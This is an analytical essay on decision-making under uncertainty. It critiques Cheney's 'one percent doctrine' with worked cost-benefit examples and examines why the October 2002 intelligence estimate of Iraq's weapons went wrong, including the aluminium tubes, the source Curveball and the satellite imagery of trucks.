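Team B argued that the Soviet threat was greater than official analysts thought. The "one percent doctrine" instead allowed that a catastrophe might be very unlikely, but called for the government to respond as though it were certain. This is partly sensible, since a government shouldn't wait for strong evidence before guarding against a nuclear attack. But treating a one percent chance as a certainty inflates the value of a precaution a hundredfold, and it makes it seem pointless to find out whether the threat is real.

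### The briefing in November 2001

A few weeks before the attacks of 11 September 2001, Osama bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, sat around a campfire in Kandahar with Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a former senior official at Pakistan's atomic energy commission who had helped to found an Islamist organisation called UTN. A Libyan informant had told the CIA that UTN had earlier asked whether Libya wanted help with nuclear weapons, according to the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (London Review of Books).

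In November the CIA's director, George Tenet, briefed Vice President Dick Cheney and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, in *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*, Cheney said that America had to find a new way to deal with a "low-probability, high-impact event". In a passage Suskind read out on PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney went on to say that if there was a one per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...". After a pause he added that the response was what mattered: "It's not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence."

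Suskind was not in the room, but he told Beckerman, who interviewed him for the *Columbia Journalism Review*, that he had more than one source for such quotations, including people whom the participants briefed afterwards. Most of his sources are anonymous. The Week's *The One Percent Doctrine* relays the reporter Barton Gellman's judgement that the book mostly reflects the views of retired intelligence professionals, who were angry with the White House. The exact words therefore rest on Suskind's reporting. The campfire meeting has better support because Tenet describes it in his memoir, according to Dawn's *Al Qaeda desperate to acquire N-bomb*.

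Suskind told The American Prospect that the rule guided American policy for years and made "mere suspicion" the standard for using American power. The best evidence for this is the National Security Strategy of September 2002, which Stern and Wiener (2006) analyse at length in *Precaution Against Terrorism*. The administration promised in the strategy to act against emerging threats "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of an attack. That wording allows for doubt about when and where the enemy will strike, but not about whether it will. But the administration also expected "rogue" states to show that they had no weapons of mass destruction, which comes close to acting on suspicion.

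Other evidence fits less well. Tenet's account of the Pakistani case mostly describes efforts to learn more. The CIA passed on its information, and Pakistani officers questioned seven of UTN's board members, though Tenet thought they were too deferential. In the American Presidency Project's *Interview of the Vice President by Tim Russert, NBC News* (2006), Cheney said that the possibility of an al-Qaeda cell with a nuclear weapon in an American city "drove our thinking". But when Russert pressed him about Iraq, he said that the intelligence had indicated to everyone that the weapons were there, rather than appealing to a small chance that they were.

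The administration was also selective. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, points out that the United States responded aggressively to terrorism and did very little about climate change, although the Iraq war had already cost it more than the Kyoto Protocol was expected to. Anyone who treated every one per cent chance of catastrophe as a certainty would have had to act on both. The Cato Institute's *Terrible Ifs* explains this kind of inconsistency more generally, arguing that when officials can't remove uncertainty, they tend to follow their existing political preferences and cite precaution as the reason. Cheney's phrase seems to describe a readiness to act on thin evidence against one kind of enemy, and was probably never a rule that anyone applied to all threats.

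### What a small chance can justify

The best defence of the doctrine is that a large enough loss justifies acting at a low probability, and Cheney was right about that. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) accepts that extra precautions are sensible against irreversible or catastrophic harms. By the threshold rule given earlier, a $1 billion precaution that would avert half of a $1 trillion loss is worth taking at any probability above 0.2 per cent. An official would be making a bad mistake by waiting to spend the $1 billion until a "preponderance of evidence" showed that the loss was more likely than not.

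He went wrong in the next step. Suppose that a nuclear attack would cost $1 trillion, that a precaution would avert half of the loss, and that the attack has a 1 per cent chance of happening. The expected saving is

0.01 × 0.5 × $1 trillion = $5 billion,

so the government should pay up to $5 billion for the precaution. If it treats the attack as certain, the first number becomes 1 and the limit rises to $500 billion. Nothing about the attack has changed. The limit is a hundred times higher because somebody has replaced a probability of 0.01 with 1.

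The difference grows with the number of threats. Given how many threat reports Richard Clarke described, it is plausible to assume fifty threats with a 1 per cent chance each.

| | One threat | Fifty threats |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit at 1% each | $5 billion | $250 billion |
| Spending limit if each is treated as certain | $500 billion | $25 trillion |
| Real threats expected | 0.01 | 0.5 |

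The American economy produced about $10.6 trillion in 2001, so the government could not have treated all fifty threats as certain. It would have had to choose among them, and the doctrine offers no basis for choosing, because it treats a threat with a 1 per cent chance and one with a 30 per cent chance as equally certain. If the fifty threats are independent and each has a 1 per cent chance of being real, there is about a 60 per cent chance that none of them is.

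A defender could reply that $1 trillion is too low. A nuclear explosion in a city might lead to a wider war or permanently change how people live, and if the true loss were $100 trillion, the ordinary calculation would justify spending $500 billion. This is a fair argument about the size of the loss, though people can dispute the figure. It doesn't justify also treating the attack as certain, which would raise the limit a hundredfold to $50 trillion. Governments may also reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin, as people do when they buy insurance. That supports a premium, which somebody would have to set and defend, but not one that grows as the threat becomes less likely.

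This is a natural mistake. Sunstein and Zeckhauser report in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that people may value removing two dreaded risks almost equally, even when one is twenty times more likely than the other. Cheney's statement makes this disregard for probability a policy.

### Why analysis stops mattering

The phrase "it's not about our analysis" does separate damage. Suppose that the precaution against the $1 trillion attack costs $20 billion. At a probability of 1 per cent it isn't worth buying, because it would save only $5 billion on average. Now suppose that investigators could find out whether the threat was real. The government would spend the $20 billion only if it was, and would then save $500 billion. The investigation is worth up to

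0.01 × ($500 billion − $20 billion) = $4.8 billion.

That would pay for a great deal of intelligence work. But a government that already treats the threat as certain will take the precaution whatever investigators find, so the investigation is worth nothing to it.

Real investigations are less conclusive than this, and sometimes there is no time for one. Even so, the 9/11 Commission wanted analysts to imagine an attack and then look for signs of it, and Cheney's rule removes the reason to look. The rule is far easier to defend if by "response" he meant that the CIA should chase a one per cent lead as hard as a strong one, because chasing leads takes fairly few resources and produces evidence. It is much worse if he meant military action.

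*The Value of an Analytic Imagination* (Soufan Center, 2012) also warns that the response may come to drive the analysis. Once a government has spent billions on fences, its analysts will feel pressure, perhaps without noticing it, to find that the fences were needed. The paper adds that a figure of "one per cent" reached by conjecture is close to meaningless, because the true probability could be almost anything. That is a bit too strong, since a conjecture can be roughly right, but it is a good reason to ask where a number came from before committing an army on the basis of it.

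Waldron uses torture as his example in the London Review of Books. Some people who oppose torture make an exception for a prisoner who knows where a nuclear bomb is hidden. The exception applies only if there is a bomb, the prisoner knows where it is, and he can be made to tell in time. If each condition has a 10 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is one in a thousand. Waldron objects that Cheney's rule lets an interrogator skip this calculation and treat the whole story as true.

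### When the response carries its own risk

So far the only cost of responding has been money, but a response can also be dangerous. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) examines this problem in the precautionary principle, a family of rules that environmental regulators use. He accepts the weak form, which lets regulators act without decisive evidence of harm. The strong form requires them to act against any scientifically plausible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that the strong form forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because each carries risks. For example, banning nuclear power removes the risk of a nuclear accident but makes people burn more coal, which is also dangerous.

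Suppose that the response to the threat of the $1 trillion attack is a military strike with a 1 per cent chance of causing a different $1 trillion disaster. On average the strike saves $5 billion and causes $10 billion of harm, so it is a bad idea even if it costs nothing to carry out. An official who treats the first disaster as certain and ignores the second will think that the strike saves $500 billion. If he treats both as certain, he will think that it saves $500 billion and causes $1 trillion of harm, and he will correctly reject it.

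That is partly luck, since rounding both risks up to certainty preserves the answer here only because they were equally likely to begin with. If the strike had a 40 per cent chance of causing the second disaster, or only a 0.1 per cent chance, the official would see the same figures and lose information he needs to decide. If he rounded up only one of the risks, he would settle the matter before comparing them.

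Spending can also lead to deaths, because it can make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites estimates of one death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million of regulatory cost. He doesn't endorse any of them, and the mechanism is disputed. On the middle estimate, $500 billion of spending would lead to about 33,000 deaths.

City Journal's *Worst-Case Scenarios* reports that Sunstein rejects Cheney's doctrine on similar grounds, because a long war fought to prevent another 11 September may inflame people and produce more terrorists. Stern and Wiener note that the American right tends to favour precaution against foreign enemies and oppose it for pollution, while the left tends to do the reverse. The Bush administration rejected the precautionary principle for beef hormones and climate change but used nearly the same language as the principle when discussing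 terrorists.

### Smallpox vaccination in 2002–03

Smallpox no longer occurs naturally, and the United States stopped vaccinating the public in 1972. After 2001, officials worried that a hostile state or a terrorist group might have kept some of the virus. In December 2002 President Bush announced that the armed forces would vaccinate about half a million personnel and that states would offer the vaccine to about as many health workers. Those health workers could then treat victims and vaccinate others after an attack. A later phase would have offered the vaccine to as many as 10 million health and emergency workers.

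Bush said the government had no information that an attack was imminent, but the fear had some basis. Two months earlier, the intelligence agencies had estimated that there was about an even chance that Iraq's weapons programme included smallpox. The chance that somebody would use it on an American city was much lower, and nobody published a figure for it.

The risks of the vaccine were better known, since doctors had given it to millions of people. It killed one or two of every million people who received it for the first time, so vaccinating 500,000 health workers would cause at most one expected death. If an attack had a 1 per cent chance, the programme would need to save about 100 lives in an attack to offset that risk, which seems plausible. Vaccinating the whole population of about 290 million in advance would cause an expected 290 to 580 deaths, and would need to save 29,000 to 58,000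 lives in an attack. That is much less plausible, because the vaccine still protects most people who receive it within about three days of exposure, so doctors could prevent many of the deaths by vaccinating people after the first cases appeared. Someone who treated the attack as certain would vaccinate everyone, because the programme would then need to save only 290 to 580 lives.

The government instead offered the vaccine to volunteers in the group for whom it made most sense, and kept enough in store for everyone else. This looks much more like ordinary weighing of risks than like the one percent doctrine, even though the government was frightened and had no specific evidence of the attack it was preparing for.

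The programme still went badly. By late 2003 fewer than 40,000 civilians had taken the vaccine. Many hospitals and nurses had declined because they could see the vaccine's risk and had heard only vague accounts of the threat. Health officials recorded 100 serious medical events among those vaccinated, including 21 cases of inflammation in or around the heart, which older records had not led them to expect. Three people died, although doctors could not show that the vaccine was the cause. Congress had set aside $100 million for the states' costs and $42 million to compensate people who were harmed.

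### The cancelled flights of Christmas 2003

On 21 December 2003 the Department of Homeland Security raised the national alert from yellow to orange. Over the next two weeks airlines cancelled nearly 30 international flights, including six by Air France between Paris and Los Angeles. NBC News reported in 2005 that an important reason was an analysis by CIA technicians, who believed they had found flight numbers, dates and map coordinates hidden in the on-screen news ticker of the Arabic channel Al Jazeera. A small software company in Nevada had supplied the supposed decoding, but there were no hidden messages. The *New York Times* later reported that French officials commissioned a study of the technique and concluded that it was a fabrication.

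Nobody seems to have published a full account of the cost. Cities spent about $70 million a week on extra security during an earlier orange alert that year, according to the US Conference of Mayors. This one lasted almost three weeks, so at that rate the cities alone would have spent about $200 million.

Grounding the aircraft can be defended even if the threat was unlikely to be real. Suppose that cancelling a flight costs $500,000 and would prevent an attack as costly as 11 September, whose cost economists often put at about $200 billion. Cancelling is then worthwhile if the flight has more than a 1 in 400,000 chance of being a target. An official who gave the decoding a one in a thousand chance of being genuine would have been right to ground the aircraft.

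The mistake was not testing the decoder first. Its operators could have run it on recordings from before al-Qaeda existed, or on a cookery programme, and checked whether it found flight numbers there too. Such a test takes days and costs very little. Without it, officials had a method that could not tell real messages from noise and could keep producing alarms for as long as there were broadcasts to decode.

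Waldron, drawing on Suskind, attributes the fear of hidden messages to the one percent doctrine. He describes large numbers of soldiers in New York's Grand Central Station at various times in 2003 because officials acted on whatever was possible and didn't "waste time with probabilities". That is his interpretation, and there is no public record of anyone citing the doctrine when the flights were cancelled. Some officials seem to have found the decoding credible, in which case they misjudged the evidence and didn't need the doctrine to act on it. The cancellations fit the doctrine better than the smallpox programme does, because officials responded before anyone had properly checked the analysis, but the link to Cheney's sentence is still a guess.

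### Can anyone do the sums?

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart have spent years applying ordinary cost-benefit analysis to counterterrorism. After 2001 the United States strengthened cockpit doors and put many more armed air marshals on flights. In 2008 Mueller and Stewart estimated that the doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved, and the marshals about $180 million. American regulators usually accept a few million dollars, so only the doors were worth the money. Multiplying the chance of a hijacking by a hundred, as one does when treating one percent as a certainty, would lower the figure for the marshals to $1.8 million, and they would also seem worth the money.

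By their calculation described earlier, $75 billion a year of extra security spending has to prevent 300 attacks like the Boston Marathon bombing to justify its cost. For attacks on the scale of 11 September, at $200 billion each, it would have to prevent three every eight years. For a nuclear attack costing $5 trillion, it would have to lower the yearly chance by 1.5 percentage points. The spending looks absurd on the first two figures but expensive and arguable on the third, at least for the part that goes on nuclear threats.

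The most serious reply to Mueller and Stewart is that rare catastrophes may account for most of the expected loss while almost never appearing in the records. Suppose attacks costing $1 billion happen once in 10 years, and each tenfold increase in cost makes an attack five times rarer.

| Cost of attack | How often | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | once in 10 years | $100 million |
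| $10 billion | once in 50 years | $200 million |
| $100 billion | once in 250 years | $400 million |
| $1 trillion | once in 1,250 years | $800 million |
| $10 trillion | once in 6,250 years | $1.6 billion |

The total is $3.1 billion a year, and $2.4 billion of it comes from the two largest kinds of attack. The chance that either appears in twenty years of records is about 2 per cent, so an analyst who relied on those records would probably greatly underestimate the average loss. Statisticians call a distribution like this fat-tailed. If the table continued, each row would add twice as much as the one before, and the total would have no limit.

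Nobody knows whether terrorism follows a pattern like this, and the evidence is hard to interpret. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the government's work on whether al-Qaeda could get weapons of mass destruction, argues in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* that the danger was real. He thinks analysts too readily treat a lack of information as a lack of threat. He also recalls that in June 2003 the government warned of a high probability that al-Qaeda would attack with such weapons within two years. No attack came, and he leaves open whether the assessment was wrong, somebody had exaggerated the threat for political reasons, or the government had prevented the attack. In 2006 Cheney told Russert that five years without an attack showed that the policy had worked, but those years might have passed without an attack even if the policy had had no effect.

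A survey cited by the Combating Terrorism Center is a little more informative. It covered 172 people indicted or convicted in Islamist terrorism cases in the United States after 11 September. None of the cases involved the use of such weapons, which suggests that ordinary recruits were not close to having one. The survey is much weaker evidence about al-Qaeda's leaders, who, according to Mowatt-Larssen, kept their nuclear and anthrax projects to themselves.

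Cato Unbound's *The Death and Rebirth of Common Sense* (2009) argues instead that a little alarm can be useful. It claims that if the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 had caused a hint of hysteria, security experts might have reviewed airline safety and easily prevented the 2001 hijackings. But the Oklahoma bomb was in a truck, so frightened officials would more likely have spent the money on concrete barriers. Even modest assumptions about hijacking justified stronger cockpit doors in 2000, and someone only had to look at the problem to see that.

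The fat-tail argument is stronger, at least against any claim that past losses show how much security is worth. But it doesn't justify the one percent doctrine, because a response can have a fat tail too. A war has a small chance of ending far worse than any recent war, and an official who counts the extreme outcomes of an attack has to count those of a war as well. *Terrible Ifs* seems to me right about the purpose of cost-benefit analysis, which never depended on certainty. The analysis gets all the potential costs into the debate and makes people admit that they are choosing. I would put more emphasis on the fact that, with fat tails, the useful result is often the probability at which a measure would break even, which readers can compare with their own view of how likely the threat is.

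Federal agencies already had to submit costly health and environmental rules to a review of their benefits and costs. Stern and Wiener could find no comparable check on counterterrorism or national security policy, and they wanted the White House to require one. When the government was deciding whether to invade Iraq, the existing review covered limits on arsenic in drinking water that cost about $200 million a year.

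## How did the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons go wrong?

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They had detected no formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War of early 1991, they learned that Iraq had been trying several ways of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had thought. In October 2002 the same agencies wrongly judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and already had chemical and biological weapons.

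President Bush appointed a commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to find out why the estimate was wrong. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) says the agencies were "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. Its chapter on Iraq, the *Case Study*, traces the error to the surprise of 1991.

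### From the Gulf War to 2002

The agencies had missed more than the nuclear programme. Before the Gulf War they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. After Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of his weapons programmes, defected in 1995, Iraq admitted making 30,165 litres and arming 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It also admitted making more of the nerve agent VX than it had declared. In 1998 American laboratories found traces of VX on fragments of an Iraqi warhead, although Iraq denied ever putting VX in a weapon. Analysts had good reason to believe that Iraq lied and that their own guesses tended to be too low.

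In 1994, US intelligence analysts agreed that Iraq was determined to rebuild its nuclear programme in secret but had not yet begun. In 1997, they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb. They had no firm evidence that it had started, but six years had passed since the Gulf War, and they could not tell whether the five to seven years had already begun. By that reasoning, a possible bomb came a year closer with each year that passed, even if no evidence of a programme appeared.

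In 1998 some of the analysts' informants reported a little theoretical nuclear research, while others said that all nuclear work had stopped. United Nations inspections ended that year because Saddam would not let the inspectors do their job, and the analysts worried that he could now work in secret more easily. But in December 2000 they still saw no sign of major steps towards a nuclear programme.

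Then, in March 2001, they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The National Intelligence Council, which oversees National Intelligence Estimates, later observed that analysts in 2002 feared another surprise like the one in 1991.

### The estimate and the search

In September 2002, while Congress debated war, Senator Richard Durbin asked for a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iraq's weapons within three weeks. The intelligence agencies usually take several months to write an NIE. They had never written one devoted to these weapons, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*. They settled the text at one long meeting, though analysts who took part doubted that more time would have changed their conclusions.

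The National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) begins with the claim that Iraq had continued its weapons programmes and had chemical and biological weapons. The agencies added that they were "seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts, and cited what they had learned after the Gulf War as proof of how much Iraq hid. They then admitted they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes.

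The public version of the estimate was more confident than the classified one. The classified version opened with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its programmes, but the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), the public version, opened with "Iraq has continued". The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* underlines the words missing from the public text. According to the WMD Commission, some of the caveats were lost in editing. Officials had been drafting a public paper since May, and they dropped phrases such as "we assess" when they tried to make the two documents match.

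American forces invaded in March 2003. At first the CIA and the military searched for weapons separately. According to a CIA history, the government created the Iraq Survey Group that May to run a proper investigation. The group interviewed scientists and officials, read captured documents and inspected sites.

| | October 2002 estimate | Iraq Survey Group's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade (moderate confidence) | No attempt to rebuild after 1991, and a declining ability to do so |
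| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile factories, and most of the programme was larger than before the Gulf War (high confidence) | Iraq destroyed its weapons, and probably its remaining bulk agent, in 1991 and 1992; no evidence of mobile factories |
| Chemical | Iraq had weapons and was making more (high confidence), with a stock of probably 100 to 500 metric tons | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stock in 1991; no credible sign of later production |
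| Drones | Probably for spreading biological agents, and a possible threat to the United States | For reconnaissance and electronic warfare |
| Missiles | Some could fly beyond the UN limit of 150 km, and Iraq had hidden up to a few dozen Scuds | Right about the range, wrong about the Scuds |

The searchers did find dozens of chemical munitions, all made before the Gulf War, and concluded that Saddam meant to resume chemical weapons work once the UN lifted its sanctions. The agencies had therefore been right about his intentions. They were also right about the range of his missiles, which they could observe from outside the country.

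### The aluminium tubes

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it, as a gas, inside a tube called a rotor. The CIA believed Iraq wanted the aluminium tubes for rotors. The Energy Department, where most of the government's nuclear experts worked, believed the tubes were casings for the Nasser 81, an Iraqi artillery rocket 81 millimetres across.

The tubes were a perfect match for Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket. The dimensions were identical, including the thickness of the walls, and Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that it used the same alloy for the rocket. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center nevertheless called rockets a "highly unlikely" use for the tubes. Its rocket specialists did not know the Nasser 81's dimensions, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. They were also wrong about the alloy, which rocket makers in Russia, Switzerland and twelve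 other countries had used.

The CIA became more confident because the Army's experts agreed with it. In early September 2002, one of its officers suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa, an Italian rocket that Iraq had copied to make the Nasser 81. The CIA rejected the idea because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

The tubes were much less suited to centrifuges. Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested them and found that they could enrich uranium, but inefficiently. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made with these tubes to make one bomb a year, and a prototype it had built before the Gulf War worked four to five times better. The CIA kept telling senior officials that every agency agreed the tubes could be used in centrifuges, but that agreement did not settle which use was more likely.

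A calculation shows how much the match with the rocket should have mattered. Suppose that analysts began 80 per cent sure that the tubes were for centrifuges. Suppose also that a rocket engineer had a 90 per cent chance of ordering exactly these dimensions, and a centrifuge engineer only a 2 per cent chance. The probability of centrifuges then falls to

(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 8 per cent.

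Iraq might have copied a rocket's dimensions on purpose to disguise a nuclear purchase, so 2 per cent is too low. But even at 20 per cent, the probability of centrifuges falls from 80 to about 47 per cent, and a disguise would have been of little use to a country that had trouble importing anything.

The CIA's best remaining evidence was that Iraq had asked for more precise manufacturing than a simple rocket seemed to need. The Iraq Survey Group also found this odd, especially since Iraq was accepting lower-quality local tubes for the same rocket. It concluded that engineers who feared their demanding boss had tightened the specifications to try to make the rockets more accurate. The Energy Department had offered a similar explanation before the war, noting that inexperienced engineers who copy foreign equipment often ask for too much precision.

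Analysts made a similar mistake about drones. Iraq's small drones could have carried biological agents, and before the Gulf War Iraq had worked on larger drones meant to carry them. Most agencies concluded that the new drones were "probably" meant for this too. They also learned that an Iraqi purchasing agent had tried to buy mapping software covering the fifty American states, and they wrote that this "strongly suggests" an interest in attacking the United States. The agent said he had ordered the software by mistake, along with some autopilots. A CIA analyst at first thought he was lying, then found an older version of the seller's website that supported his story. Several analysts asked for weaker wording, but their concerns didn't reach the CIA's director, George Tenet, until after the final meeting, and the word "strongly" stayed in. By March 2003 the CIA was telling officials that the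 order might have been an accident.

### Curveball

In early 2000 an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum abroad told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. The service passed his claims to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) but refused to let Americans debrief him. By September 2001 the DIA had distributed almost 100 reports from the engineer, codenamed Curveball.

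The DIA's collectors did not check whether Curveball was honest, because they thought that was the analysts' job. The analysts checked whether the factories he described could work, and found that they could. In the estimate they called him "credible", apparently meaning only that his account was technically plausible. Most readers would have thought that somebody had checked whether he was honest.

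There were warnings about Curveball. An American official who met him once, in May 2000, noticed that he had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English. The foreign service had refused earlier meetings by saying that he spoke none. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his account, but that some of his behaviour was typical of people who make things up. Satellite photographs also showed a wall across the route that he said the mobile factories used. Analysts discounted this and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites.

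The estimate attributed its claims about the mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources". Besides Curveball, there were three sources, each of whom had provided one report on the subject. The DIA had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts started using it again two months later. Another took back his story in 2003.

The number of independent sources matters much more than the number of reports. If each source has a 30 per cent chance of lying, the chance that three independent sources are all lying is under 3 per cent. If one such source sends 100 reports, the chance that he is lying is still 30 per cent.

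Around the time of the estimate, an officer from the service handling Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator and that meeting him would be "a waste of time". The division chief says he passed the warning on, and one of his subordinates argued against relying on Curveball at a heated meeting in December. Senior officials remember these warnings differently or not at all. The WMD Commission was confident that some doubts reached the CIA's deputy director, but it found no evidence that anyone told Secretary of State Colin Powell. Powell used Curveball's claims in his speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003.

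After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had been fired in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began at his office. He had also been abroad in 1998, although he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at one of the factories that year. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and the agencies withdrew his reports in May.

### Trucks and photographs

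The judgement that Iraq was making chemical weapons again rested mainly on satellite photographs of trucks. In the 1980s Iraq had often used a distinctive tanker, the "Samarra-type" truck, when it moved chemical weapons. From March 2002 analysts saw suspicious activity at about 11 sites, including these tankers, unusual guards and, in at least one place, freshly levelled soil. They called the movement of goods between depots "transshipment", and they reasoned in three steps:

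1. The tankers showed that Iraq was moving chemical weapons.
2. There were so many shipments that the army must already have been supplied with these weapons.
3. Iraq must therefore have made more of them within the past year.

The argument depends on the first step, but tankers can also carry water for drinking or putting out fires. After the war, government photo analysts re-examined Al Musayyib, one of the most suspicious sites, with the help of interviews and inspections on the ground. They concluded that the activity there was ordinary maintenance and supply work.

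The apparent increase in activity may also have been an illusion. The United States more than doubled its photography of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and it expanded coverage in March 2002, the same month analysts began to notice more shipments. Many of the analysts did not know that coverage had expanded.

If a tanker visits a depot on one day in ten, 20 photographs taken on different days will show it about twice and 50 will show it about five times, even though the depot is no busier. To tell whether activity has increased, an analyst has to divide the sightings by the number of photographs and compare the result with an earlier rate. Al Musayyib had no such rate, because satellites had not photographed it regularly before.

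### Up to 500 tons

In 1999 the agencies estimated that Iraq had between 10 and 100 metric tons of chemical agent and might be able to make another 200 from missing ingredients. In 2002 they raised the estimate to at least 100 tons and possibly 500, much of it supposedly added in the past year.

Nobody had seen this stockpile. Analysts drew the figures largely from gaps in Iraq's accounts and from estimates of its factories' capacity and its stocks of ingredients. Inspectors had compared how much Iraq said it had made with how much it could show it had used or destroyed. In 1998 they found an Iraqi air force document suggesting that Iraq had used fewer chemical weapons in its war with Iran than they had thought, which left more weapons unaccounted for. Analysts based the upper limit of 500 tons on factors including how much Iraq had owned before the Gulf War and how much it could deliver.

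A gap of this kind is weak evidence of a hidden stockpile. Suppose a country made 3,000 tons of agent, used 2,400 in a war and destroyed 500 in front of inspectors. That leaves 100 tons missing. But if the figure for wartime use could be off by 5 per cent either way, or 120 tons, the true remainder could be anywhere from zero to 220 tons. The country might also have destroyed the missing agent without keeping records, which is roughly what Iraq did in 1991. Iraq's gap was a good reason to send inspectors, but it was not proof that the weapons still existed.

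In the estimate, the agencies admitted they had "little specific information" on the stockpile, and in a follow-up paper that November they wrote that they had "almost no information on the size, composition, or location" of it. They still repeated the figure of 100 to 500 tons in January 2003.

### Asking Iraq to prove a negative

These errors had a common cause. Analysts began by assuming that Iraq probably still had weapons, and over time they came to require evidence that it did not. The CIA's nuclear analysts told the WMD Commission that only specific information from a reliable and very well-placed person could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. That standard was nearly impossible to meet, because perhaps six or seven senior Iraqis knew that Saddam had halted his weapons programmes, and in 2001 the CIA had only a handful of informants in the country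 on any subject.

Some people told the agencies before the war that Iraq had no such weapons, but intelligence officers tended to dismiss this as disinformation. One source, who may have come closer to the truth than anyone else, said Iraq could never admit to having none because that would be like suicide in the Middle East.

Analysts also treated contrary evidence as a sign of deception. When Iraq said that the aluminium tubes were for rockets, they called this a "cover story". Iraq would have said this whether or not it was true, so the statement should have barely changed the probability that the tubes were for centrifuges, but some analysts counted it as support for that theory. After UN inspectors had searched for mobile factories for years without finding any, the CIA wrote that these "fruitless searches" showed how well Iraq had hidden them. Team B had made the same mistake when it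 took the lack of evidence for the submarine detector as a sign that it might exist.

Powell made a similar mistake in his UN speech. He quoted an intercepted order from one Iraqi officer to another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they appeared, and presented it as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons from inspectors. According to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, a later Pentagon study of Iraqi records found that he and the intelligence agencies had misunderstood the order. Iraq was trying to cooperate when the order was given, but its past made even its cooperation look suspicious.

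Analysts had good reason to suspect deception, since Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, but they needed separate evidence that it was still doing so. They should have asked what they would expect to see if Iraq were telling the truth, and then checked whether they were seeing it.

In 12 years the agencies did not produce a single paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. One senior intelligence officer said the idea was so far from what analysts believed that it would have been hard to publish even as an exercise. The WMD Commission later recommended contrarian teams for this kind of problem. It blamed "a lack of analytical imagination", although analysts had imagined many ways Iraq might hide weapons.

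The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam had destroyed his weapons because he feared that inspectors would find them and that the UN would keep its sanctions in place. But he didn't want Iran to know how weak he was, so he kept the destruction secret and went on obstructing inspectors. He told his own generals only in late 2002, and they were surprised. The CIA reviewed its mistake in a January 2006 paper, *Misreading Intentions*. beSpacific's *National Security Archive FOIA Request Surfaces WMD Document* reports that the reviewers blamed analysts for not viewing this behaviour "through an Iraqi prism". In a passage quoted in PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012), the reviewers concluded that Iraq's statements had been mostly accurate by the end of 1995. The agencies, which had believed Iraq too readily before 1991, went on disbelieving it for years afterwards.

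### Worst-case analysis without a label

The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgement, but analysts said that the approaching war affected how they worked. They expected American soldiers to face whatever weapons Iraq had, so they leaned towards worst-case analysis, but they did not tell their readers this. By contrast, the CIA's Counterterrorism Center disclosed in a paper on possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda that it had been deliberately aggressive in connecting scraps of evidence.

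The label matters because a general should issue protective suits even if a chemical attack is unlikely, while a president deciding whether to start a war should want a much higher probability that the weapons exist. Analysts helped the general by describing the worst case, but a president who mistook it for the likeliest case would think the argument for war was stronger than it was.

### How uncertainty disappeared

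The three steps about the tankers are an example of layering, in which analysts build one uncertain judgement on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. Suppose that each step has an 80 per cent chance of being right, provided that the steps before it are right. The chance that all three are right is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

or about 51 per cent. An analyst who treats each step as settled before going on to the next will think that the final conclusion is 80 per cent likely. If the first step has only an even chance, because a tanker might as easily be carrying water, the figure falls to 32 per cent. Iraq could still have been making chemical weapons even if the argument about the tankers was wrong, but analysts would have needed separate evidence for that.

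Layering also happened over the years. The 1999 estimate of up to 100 tons was based on gaps in Iraq's accounts. The 2002 estimate used that upper limit as its lower limit and did not make clear where the figure had originally come from.

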